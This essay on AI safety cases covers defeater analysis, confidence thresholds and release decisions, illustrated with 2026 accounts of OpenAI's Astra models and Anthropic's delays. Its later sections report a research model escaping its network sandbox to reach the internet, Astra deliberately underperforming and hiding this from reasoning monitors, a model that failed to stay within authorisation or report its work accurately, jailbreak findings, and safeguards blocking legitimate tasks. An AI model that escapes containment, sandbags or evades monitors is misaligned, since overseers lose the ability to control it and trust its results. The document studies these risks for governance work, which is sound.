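When an assessor's confidence in a safety case is 90% and release requires 98.5%, the developer has to find out which doubts account for the gap. Investigation will show that some of them are mistaken. If a doubt is justified, the developer has to change the system, make a weaker claim, or get someone to accept the doubt openly.

### Finding the doubts

People who build a safety case for their own company's product usually want the case to succeed, which can lead even honest people into motivated reasoning. A tester who expects a model to be harmless may choose hacking tasks that don't bring out its skills, see it fail, and take the failure as confirmation.

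Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of searching for defeaters, with the developer revising the case after each. The team that wrote the case does the first round. Its members can hold a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. They can also ask a language model to suggest defeaters, or work through a checklist. Barrett and colleagues' checklist covers shifts in the meaning of key terms, since an author might define "uplift" more strictly at the top of the argument than further down. It also covers circular reasoning, as when the designers of a test assumed that AI systems lack the ability it is meant to measure.

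Colleagues who did not work on the safety case search it for flaws next. They know the company's systems well, but they also share its deadlines and its hopes for the product, so outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies and independent researchers carry out the last round. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system which found that the system could launch by accident. Someone involved attributed this finding partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

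Barrett and colleagues compare this arrangement to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. That works only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A reviewer with two weeks, limited access to the model and a contract that the developer may not renew can't match a team that has worked on the case for a year. Opposing biases also can't correct a mistake that both sides make, such as assuming that criminals won't pay for long model runs.

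Reviewers can lose some of their independence by reading the developer's conclusions first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that they decide which parts of a case are weakest, and how serious the remaining risks are, before they read the developer's assessment.

Anyone whose confidence in a safety case falls short should question the target as well as the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) logs defeaters for an example safety case whose top-level claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000. One open entry is that the case contains no derivation of that target and no assessment of confidence. The log rates this problem "moderate", which seems lenient, because without a derivation nobody can say how much confidence the case needs.

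### How a doubt changes the claims above it

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) classifies each claim as true, false or unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the argument has not established it. The table shows what happens when a defeater targets a claim that the argument would otherwise support.

| Result of investigating the defeater | Claim it targets | Claims above |
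|---|---|---|
| Refuted: the doubt was mistaken | As before the doubt | As before the doubt |
| Sustained: the doubt was right | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Unresolved | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Sustained, and the exact opposite of the claim | False | Unsupported |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | As before the doubt | As before the doubt |

If D2 is right that staff won't follow the emergency protocol under pressure, a successful drill no longer shows that the developer will take the system offline within a day. The developer might still do so for some other reason, such as an order from a regulator, so the claim is unsupported rather than false. If investigators instead establish that a shutdown takes three days, the one-day claim is false. Even then, the seven-day claim above it is only unsupported, because the other steps might be quick enough to make up the time. Concluding that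 a claim is false because one of its premises is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

These rules treat an uninvestigated worry as severely as a proven flaw, so a developer can't make progress by leaving awkward questions unanswered. The defeater log with the 1 in 10,000 target comes with a note that open entries are not evidence that the case will fail. This is true, but the case isn't ready to support a release until somebody resolves them.

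Accepting a doubt, the last row of the table, is the easiest response to abuse. It has the same effect on the argument's logic as disproving the doubt, so a team could clear its whole list by accepting everything. In the case the outside reviewers examined, Google DeepMind called the defeaters it had found important but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers had to assume that it considered the remaining risks acceptable. They object that nobody can accept residual risks while a case still has unmitigated defeaters.

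### Whether refuting a doubt adds confidence

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore confidence to its earlier level or increase it beyond that. Bloomfield and colleagues say a refutation cancels the doubt and leaves the original case "unscathed", which suggests that confidence returns to its earlier level. Supporters of eliminative argumentation, who argue for a claim by ruling out the reasons it might be false, think confidence increases.

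One proposed measure of confidence in a safety case is the "Baconian probability", which Diemert and colleagues describe as the number of resolved defeaters, or objections, beside the total. A case with nine of its ten defeaters resolved scores 9|10. The score doesn't show how much confidence each resolution adds, and it gives a trivial objection the same weight as a fatal one. A developer could move from 9|10 to 99|100 by inventing 90 easy objections and answering them, without resolving the one that matters.

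The answer depends on whether the earlier estimate already allowed for the doubt. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim after allowing for a 20% chance that a certain defeater holds. They would be 60% confident if it held and 97.5% confident if it didn't:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.90.

For this assessor, refuting the defeater raises confidence to 97.5%. Another assessor might have reached 90% without thinking of the defeater. Their confidence should fall when they hear about it and return to about 90% when somebody refutes it. A developer that ignores a defeater while it is open, then takes credit for refuting it, counts the rise in confidence but not the fall that should have come first. Assessors can guard against this by recording their confidence before the defeater is raised, while it is open, and after it is resolved.

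### Which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that challenge a step of reasoning, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes can make other work obsolete. They rank the rest with a priority score:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

Here probability is the chance that the defeater is right, and impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if it turned out to be wrong. Effort is the team's own rating of the work involved, from 0 to 1. The full formula also weights each input, but Barrett and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in their example, which uses invented figures. The last row of the table shows the result when probability and impact are multiplied.

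| | D1: attacks go undetected for weeks | D2: staff ignore the shutdown protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Score, adding** | **1.38** | **0.85** |
| Score, multiplying | 0.10 | 0.02 |

D1 ranks first whether the terms are added or multiplied. But when they are added, the larger term mostly determines the score, and here the probabilities are 9 and 22 times the impacts. A third doubt might be 90% likely to be right, take an effort of 0.6, and make no difference to confidence in the top-level claim. Adding would give it a score of 1.5, ahead of both D1 and D2, while multiplying would give it zero. Barrett and colleagues notice the imbalance and advise teams to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Reweighting can reduce the problem but not remove it, because an irrelevant doubt will keep a positive score as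 long as probability has any weight.

Multiplying the chance that a doubt is right by its impact isn't quite correct either, because the impact is the benefit if the doubt is wrong. The expected gain in confidence from an investigation is the chance of refuting the doubt times the impact. With the example's unrounded impacts of 0.073 and 0.022, the gain is 0.25 × 0.073 = 0.018 for D1 and 0.35 × 0.022 = 0.008 for D2. Investigating D1 gains about three times as much per unit of effort.

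A team that wants to find out as early as possible whether its case has a fatal flaw should rank doubts by probability divided by effort, which gives 1.25 for D1 and 0.81 for D2. If the team starts with D1, it expects to spend 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80 units of effort before it either finds a flaw or clears both doubts. If it starts with D2, it expects to spend 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.01. Barrett and colleagues' score comes close to this ranking because impact adds so little to it, so the score is a reasonable guide to finding fatal flaws quickly but a poor one to gaining confidence. All of these versions assume that the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that a single test might settle two doubts, or that fixing one might make another irrelevant.

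The inputs should also be consistent with one another. In the example, confidence in one-day detection is 60% now and would be 85% if D1 were refuted. With a 25% chance of refuting D1, these figures imply about 52% confidence even if D1 is right. But somebody who accepts D1, that attacks go unnoticed for weeks, can hardly think monitoring will probably catch every attack within a day. A real team that found such a conflict would have to revise at least one of its figures before ranking anything.

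A ranking also doesn't show whether the work will be enough. By the product rule, refuting both D1 and D2 would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 28%. Before investigating, a team should calculate how confident it would be if every investigation went well. If that confidence is still below the threshold, the team should redesign the system or the argument first.

### Changing the system and testing it again

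When a doubt proves correct, the most direct response is to change the system. For D1, Barrett and colleagues suggest reducing the model's ability to carry out novel attacks and then collecting new evidence. For D2, they suggest having an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions, so that the people who would lose money from a shutdown don't decide alone. Bloomfield and colleagues mention adding a monitor that detects a hazardous condition while the system is running and keeps it from causing harm.

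Safeguards can also make some doubts less serious. Many of the defeaters in the example safety case with the 1 in 10,000 target would be fatal to an inability argument on its own, but they matter less there because the case relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. A developer that switches to a safeguard argument will need to search for defeaters again, because its case now depends on whether attackers can get past the safeguards. If the system is sound but the evidence is thin, adding a second line of evidence that would fail for different reasons may be enough.

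After a change, the old test results describe a system that no longer exists. The developer has to test the new version, and repeated testing creates a problem of its own. Suppose a safeguard just misses its target, and none of the team's changes improves it. A test plan designed for 98.5% confidence would pass such a safeguard by luck up to 1.5% of the time. If the team tests five versions, the chance that at least one passes is

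1 − 0.985⁵ = 7.3%.

To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing at 1.5% over five attempts, each test would need about 99.7% confidence. For the target of 1 successful campaign in 200, each version would then need about 1,160 clean campaigns instead of 838. The developer should therefore tell the assessor about every version that failed, and should use new attacks for each test so that a version can't pass just because the developer fixed the weaknesses the last red team found.

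### Weakening the claim

A developer can also keep the system as it is and claim less about it. Suppose its red team has run 700 campaigns without a success. That gives 97.0% confidence that at most 1 campaign in 200 gets past the safeguards, which is short of the required 98.5%. But the same 700 campaigns give 99.9% confidence that at most 1 in 100 does. With harm at 0.1 a year if the safeguards do nothing, the weaker claim corresponds to a risk of 0.001 a year, and the confidence it requires is

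(0.1 − 0.002)/(0.1 − 0.001) = 99.0%.

The weaker claim passes with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points, which leaves room for doubts that the number of tests doesn't address, such as how closely the red team resembled real attackers.

Weakening the claim is legitimate because the regulator's limit is still 0.002 a year. The stronger claim failed partly because the calculation treats any safeguard that misses the 1 in 200 target as if it did nothing, even one that lets through 1 campaign in 150. The weaker claim no longer counts such near misses as total failures. The argument works here because 0.1 is the risk with no protection. A developer that instead uses an average risk across the ways its claim could be false has to re-estimate that average for the weaker claim, because the cases in which the weaker claim is false are worse.

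Weakening a claim also raises the confidence it needs. The developer can't weaken the claim as far as 1 campaign in 50, because the corresponding risk of 0.002 a year already equals the regulator's limit, and any doubt about the claim would push the total risk over it.

Now suppose the developer keeps its original claim and persuades the regulator to raise the limit to 0.004. The required confidence drops to about 96.5%, so the 97.0% it already has is enough. The public now has to tolerate twice the risk, although nobody has learned anything new about the safeguards. This fits the target to the result, and developers that set their own limits can do it without asking anyone. One protection is to write down both the limit and any fallback claims before testing begins.

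Relaxing one part of an argument can also create a gap in another. If the developer can't take the system offline within seven days, it might claim that it can do so within 14. But the fragment's historical evidence covers losses only in the seven days after an attack is detected, so the developer would need new evidence that losses over 14 days would also stay below $1 billion.

### Accepting what is left

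Some doubts remain after this work. Barrett and colleagues list three categories of residual doubt from Assurance 2.0 and suggest a fourth. The cyber examples here are illustrative.

- Deductiveness doubts concern gaps in the logic, such as a list of attack types that may be incomplete.
- Evidential doubts concern the quality or amount of evidence. After a careful weighing of each item, what remains may be a small weakness that many items share, for instance if every hacking test used the same slightly dated software tools.
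- Interior doubts concern reasoning that is valid but doesn't hold in the context of use. An argument that bans stop repeat offenders, for example, fails where criminals can easily buy stolen accounts.
- Contextual doubts, the proposed addition, concern events outside the developer's control, such as hospitals falling behind on security updates.

Somebody then has to assess how much harm each doubt could lead to and how likely that is, and decide whether to accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of a system built to tolerate two faults. There may be good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault could still occur. They say that some such risks may be judged unacceptable, which should prompt a review, and others acceptable or unavoidable, but that people must make this decision consciously and record it in the case. Few risks from an AI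 release are unavoidable, since the developer can usually delay it.

Small risks also add up. If a developer accepts 20 doubts and each adds 0.0001 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, together they reach the regulator's limit of 0.002. The person who accepts the twentieth doubt therefore needs to know about the other 19.

### Novel attacks

Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 requires this risk assessment but doesn't explain how to do it. They tried to apply the requirement to D1, treating it as a minor doubt about late detection. To accept the doubt, experts would have to estimate how likely a novel attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day, and how much damage it would do. But Goemans and colleagues included monitoring in their template because nobody can assess novel attacks in advance, so accepting a doubt about monitoring would require the same assessment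 that monitoring was meant to make unnecessary. In making it, the experts would also have to judge directly whether the release poses an unacceptable cyber risk, which is the claim that the whole safety case was meant to establish.

Even without knowing what an attack will look like, a developer can estimate how much more damage slow detection would allow. If detection takes 30 days instead of one, and the other steps go to plan, the system stays online for 36 days instead of seven. An attack that does the same damage every day would then do about five times as much in total, and one whose daily damage doubles every week would do about 34 times as much. A developer can use these figures to decide how fast its monitoring has to be, but not to estimate how likely a novel attack is.

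Monitoring after release may gradually supply some of the missing information. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with specialised firms and government agencies and joining networks through which companies share threat reports. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers discover what AI systems can do only after training them, and sometimes only after release. They propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements and having government bodies or accredited third parties check whether safeguards remain effective. They also point out that a company whose product uses another company's model may not control when that model changes, so the product's safety case could suddenly become out of date.

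A lack of alarms from monitoring is weak evidence of safety, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is using the model for a novel attack this month. If monitoring catches half of such attacks, a month without an alarm lowers the chance to about 5%. If it catches only one in ten, the chance is still about 9%. The developer can estimate the catch rate by having a red team stage unfamiliar attacks without warning the monitoring staff. This only tests attacks the red team can think of, and the catch rate for others may be very different.

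Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, the ability to limit the damage from an unforeseen attack, and arguing that it would be sufficient. A hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from many kinds of attack, and limiting how much work one account can do with the model restricts many kinds of misuse. But the developer doesn't control the hospital's backups, and a new kind of attack might target them. Taking the model offline also doesn't delete malicious software that attackers have already built with it, so the damage can continue after the seven days.

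An argument from resilience therefore has to establish a limit on the total damage from attacks that nobody can describe yet, including damage after the shutdown. If the developer can't do this, it has no good grounds for calling D1 minor, and the case fails.

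## Deciding on release when the required confidence is out of reach

Suppose an assessor has investigated every open doubt and has only 90% confidence that a developer's safeguards stop all but 1 campaign in 200, but public release requires 98.5% confidence. The developer can assume the model is more dangerous than its tests have proved, offer it to fewer people, wait, keep it in-house, or release it and admit that confidence fell short. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried versions of all of these.

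### How each choice changes the risk

At 90% confidence, the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack in the running example is

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01,

about five times the regulator's limit of 0.002. Admitting the shortfall doesn't change this figure. It gives a regulator the chance to object, and hospitals and power companies some warning, so it is better than releasing the model quietly, but nobody should count it as a safeguard.

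Limiting access does change the figure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts release to certain users, or for certain tasks, as deployment, so a developer can build a separate safety case for a narrower release. If fewer attackers can reach the model, less harm follows if the safeguards don't work. The table assumes that the developer still claims to stop all but 1 campaign in 200.

| Potential misuse, compared with public release | Attacks per year if the safeguards do nothing | Confidence required |
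|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 | 98.5% |
| Half | 0.05 | 96.5% |
| One-fifth | 0.02 | 90.5% |
| One-tenth | 0.01 | 80.4% |
| One-fiftieth | 0.002 | None |

An assessor with 90% confidence would narrowly reject the one-fifth release and accept the one-tenth release. The access limits need evidence too. If they could fail completely, for reasons unrelated to the other safeguards, and return the rate to 0.1 a year, the one-tenth release would stay within the regulator's limit only if the chance of such a failure were below about 10%.

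Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to collect evidence or improve the system. Suppose a developer planned 838 test campaigns and has run 700 without a success. At 20 a week, it needs another seven weeks. But if the doubt is about how executives will behave in an emergency, nobody can say how many weeks would settle it. Keeping the model in-house removes the risk from customers, but somebody could still steal it, and the company's staff will use it.

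### Putting a number on "cannot rule out"

A developer that isn't sure whether its model has a dangerous ability can assume that it does and apply the matching safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did this in 2025, when they could not rule out through testing that new models would help people create biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). OpenAI took the same precaution for hacking in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability.

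In August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of test results and experts' assessments that it "cannot rule out" abilities at the next level, "Critical", in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing the model.

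One objection to "cannot rule out" is that it doesn't specify a probability. Read literally, it covers both a 0.1% chance and a 60% chance, and it would apply to every model because no test can show that the chance is zero. The Frontier Model Forum lists among the industry's open questions how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

A developer could itself supply the probability that "we cannot rule it out" stands for. In the running example, a capable model without safeguards leads to billion-dollar attacks at a rate of 0.1 a year, so a 2% chance that the model is capable is enough to reach the regulator's limit of 0.002 a year. "We cannot rule it out" would then mean "we think the chance that the model is capable is above 2%".

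Developers can also score tests cautiously. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counts a refusal to answer a biology question as a correct answer, because a model that refuses may well know the answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63%, which is below OpenAI's warning line of 80%, to 90%, which is above it.

Treating a harmless model as dangerous costs money and irritates customers, but this is usually a better mistake than treating a dangerous model as harmless. However, the classification only decides which safeguards the developer must apply. Whether those safeguards are good enough is a separate claim, and a developer can't support it by saying that it "cannot rule out" that they work.

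### Releasing a Critical model

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, which it now believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. Two days later it released the model. Semafor compared this phased approach with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

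OpenAI's own framework sets the standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Path to Astra* doesn't specify what probability of severe harm would be low enough, or how confident the company had to be that Astra was below it. The published threat model has some of the material needed to make a claim about that probability. OpenAI assesses misuse at the level of whole campaigns, and its scenarios include a break-in at an international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The public summary gives no probability for any scenario.

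OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary but withheld some details, including information that could help attackers. Withholding such information from the public is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out letting a regulator or an outside assessor with security clearance read the full report.

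Outsiders tested parts of the case. The security company Irregular measured Astra's hacking skills. Four private red-teaming organisations, given more information about the safeguards than customers get, tried to bypass them and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and added mitigations. AISI studied how well Astra could control or hide its reasoning, but had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent. OpenAI's account of the final decision mentions only the advisory group and the leadership, so the outsiders seem to have checked evidence rather than the argument as a whole.

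The published results are hard to turn into the claims a safety case needs. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would get at least one answer nearly 60% of the time. That overstates the risk from the whole system, because OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring to the model's own refusals. In another test, OpenAI lets an automated attacker adapt over several turns and passes the model only if it withstands every attempt in a fixed budget. This is closer to what an assessor wants, but it also tests the model without its other safeguards.

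OpenAI was also fairly open about weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to, and it lists this among the most important facts about the launch. The system card warns that the new monitoring may miss bad behaviour or intervene too late, and that it doesn't cover one of the interfaces customers use to access the model. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

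Critics can turn each of these admissions into a defeater. An assessor would still need to know which claim each weakness weakens, and how confident OpenAI is in that claim given the weakness. Without this, a reader knows that OpenAI saw the problems and released the model anyway, but can't tell whether the problems came close to changing the decision.

### Models and training runs held back

In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both problems concern the model's own behavior rather than its misuse by criminals, so a safety case about misuse could have passed even if releasing the model would have been a mistake.

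OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The explanation Bloomberg quotes contains no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or by how much GPT-6.2 passed. An assessor should also count the two versions as two attempts at the same test.

OpenAI had meanwhile found that holding back a release isn't enough. On 20 September a research model that was still in training and had no customers used a flaw in the network set-up to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

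Partly for this reason, OpenAI now uses safety cases before release as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Requiring "stronger" evidence does not set a threshold, but a developer that builds its safety case during training can change the system while changes are still easy to make.

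The same policy covers a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That is far less than the one day the seven-day fragment allows for a shutdown, but the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the instruction, and the fragment's defeater D2 is about whether anybody will give it. The figure also applies to research work, not to a model that thousands of businesses are using.

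Another of OpenAI's rules deals with D2 more directly. Staff who receive a serious alert about a model in training must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The work therefore stops by default if the doubt is unresolved, and nobody has to convince others that the doubt is serious enough. A release decision could have the same default.

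News reports in late November suggested that the next decisions would be harder. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies were discussing whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or open them only for narrow purposes such as mathematics and science. Anthropic told reporters that internal use isn't automatically safe either. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt.

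On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Some headlines mistakenly described this as a delayed release. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and raise its alignment standards, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

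That means the delay ends when Anthropic itself is satisfied. Its standard may be demanding, but an outsider would need to know what has to be finished by January and who will confirm it to judge whether Anthropic ends the delay too soon.

### Inability arguments about the strongest models

OpenAI can't make an inability argument about Astra's hacking skills, since it has said publicly that the model has them. Developers of models nearly as strong may still want to make one, but the tests of Astra show how easily they could get it wrong.

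Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer with only these results could plausibly have claimed that its model can't break into well-defended systems.

OpenAI's own experts gave Astra longer tasks, let it use up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it broke out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Testers who stopped the browser attack after a day would have recorded a failure. The two groups may also mean different things by "hardened",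 so a safety case would have to define the term. Even if the seven hardest challenges had been a random sample of such targets, seven failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

The strongest models may also be able to fail tests on purpose without anyone noticing. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told them to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor still caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

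Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, which is no evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But an inability argument now also has to claim that the model was trying, and the usual way of checking this has become much weaker. The argument therefore depends partly on trusting the model, which inability arguments were supposed to make unnecessary.

OpenAI still uses an inability argument in biology. It decided that Astra doesn't need Critical safeguards there because the model scored below the warning line on all four of its current tests for that level. OpenAI set the line for three of the tests with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls its thresholds preliminary. It tested a version of the model with the refusals removed, so refusals should not have lowered the scores. An argument like this can be reasonable when the scores are far below the line. When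 they are close to it, assuming that the model has the ability is safer and probably takes less work than proving that it doesn't.

### Defenders and rivals

Restrictions hinder people who are trying to protect their own systems. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real and worth fixing. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for one with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. An IT contractor at a small hospital who can't get into the programme loses most of this help.

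OpenAI warned that the safeguards may also block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

These losses are a good reason to expand vetted access quickly, but not to accept lower confidence in the safeguards for everybody else, because most of the benefit to defenders comes from people the developer could identify. However, attackers could take over trusted accounts, which have far more powerful functions than ordinary ones. OpenAI includes this risk in its threat model and requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security.

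The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If another company will release an equally capable model next month, a developer that holds back gives up income and influence while the public faces much the same danger. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both staging or slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the policy it rewrote in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same model with the same evidence could therefore go ahead or not, depending on how close the nearest competitor is.

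Withholding a model also gains only limited time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Even a year is valuable, because an unprotected model in the running example causes an expected $100 million of damage a year, and defenders could use the time to fix flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit.

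Competition can affect how much harm a release adds, but not whether the safeguards work. It therefore belongs in the estimates of p and q, with the rival's model and expected release date written down.

The commercial cost of caution may also be smaller than companies fear. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 8% after it announced its delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company. Anthropic also urged federal pauses in AI training, Johnson reports, and such a pause would bind its rivals too.

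### Acceptance criteria and safety margins in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to requiring a threshold than the company frameworks do. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For serious risks, including cyberattacks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

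Under the Code, the signatory must also leave a safety margin. This should allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, mistakes in the assessment (such as testers failing to draw out an ability), and attackers getting round the safeguards. The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then assess the risk again.

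The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how confident the company must be. The algebra of required confidence can be used to calculate both, because the margin is the difference between the risk a regulator tolerates and the risk the developer claims. In the running example, the margin is 0.002 − 0.0005 = 0.0015 a year, enough to cover about 1.5% doubt about the safeguards. An assessor with 10% doubt would need a margin of about 0.01, which is five times the entire limit, so no claim could provide it. The developer would have to restrict access or improve its evidence.

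OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, three months before it designated Astra as Critical. The framework explains how OpenAI's practices align with the Code. Critical is the top cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so if OpenAI uses those levels as its tiers, the Code would require it to define a higher one. This matters because a company whose model has already reached the top of its scale has no written point at which it would decide that the next model is too dangerous.

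### What the decision-maker should receive

Whoever decides on the release needs a short report that they can question. It should start with a judgement that a named assessor has signed, for example:

> I have 90% confidence that at most 1 campaign in 200 gets past the safeguards of the October version, but public release requires 98.5%. I recommend releasing it only to vetted security firms. My main doubt is that none of our testers has attacked an industrial control system. One of the four assessors would allow public release.

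Signing the assessment gives the assessor a reason to be careful, and the decision-maker can use the stated doubt to know what to ask about. The decision-maker should sign separately to accept the risk, including the total of any residual doubts. OpenAI sensibly has one group recommend and another decide, though both are inside the company. If the decision-maker overrules the assessor because of a rival's plans or a product deadline, the report should record that reason and leave the 90% unchanged.

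The report should describe the quality of the evidence next to the confidence figure instead of adjusting the figure to reflect it. Two claims can both have 97% confidence even though one rests on 700 clean test campaigns and the other on a manager's opinion of the on-call team. One way to compare them is to estimate how far each figure would move after one bad result. If the next campaign got past the safeguards, the statistical confidence that at most 1 in 200 succeeds would fall from 97.0% to about 86.5%. If the on-call team failed its next drill, the manager's 97% might fall to 50%. The report should also give the date of each test, the model version, the limits on time and computing, and who ran the test. A reader could then see, for instance, that testers cut off every attack at 24 hours.

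Finally, the report should list the events that would invalidate the safety case after release, each with a response that takes effect without waiting for a meeting. The entries below are examples.

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the released version | Switch off advanced cyber functions until a retest |
| The developer changes the model or its safeguards | Keep the old version in service until tests on the new one finish |
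| Attackers take over more than 1 in 1,000 vetted accounts | Suspend vetted access and check every account |
| Monitoring fails for more than an hour | Block high-risk requests until it works again |
| The developer offers the model in a new product | Treat the product as a new release with its own case |

Such events are common. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff had limited access to a model for long tasks, which failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and restored limited access. The last entry in the table has a precedent too. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously gives attackers different opportunities from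 a chatbot that responds only when prompted, so evidence about one may not cover the other.

The report also needs an expiry date, perhaps three months after release. Criminals who find a way past the safeguards have good reason to keep it secret, so the developer may never learn of a bypass that invalidates the safety case.
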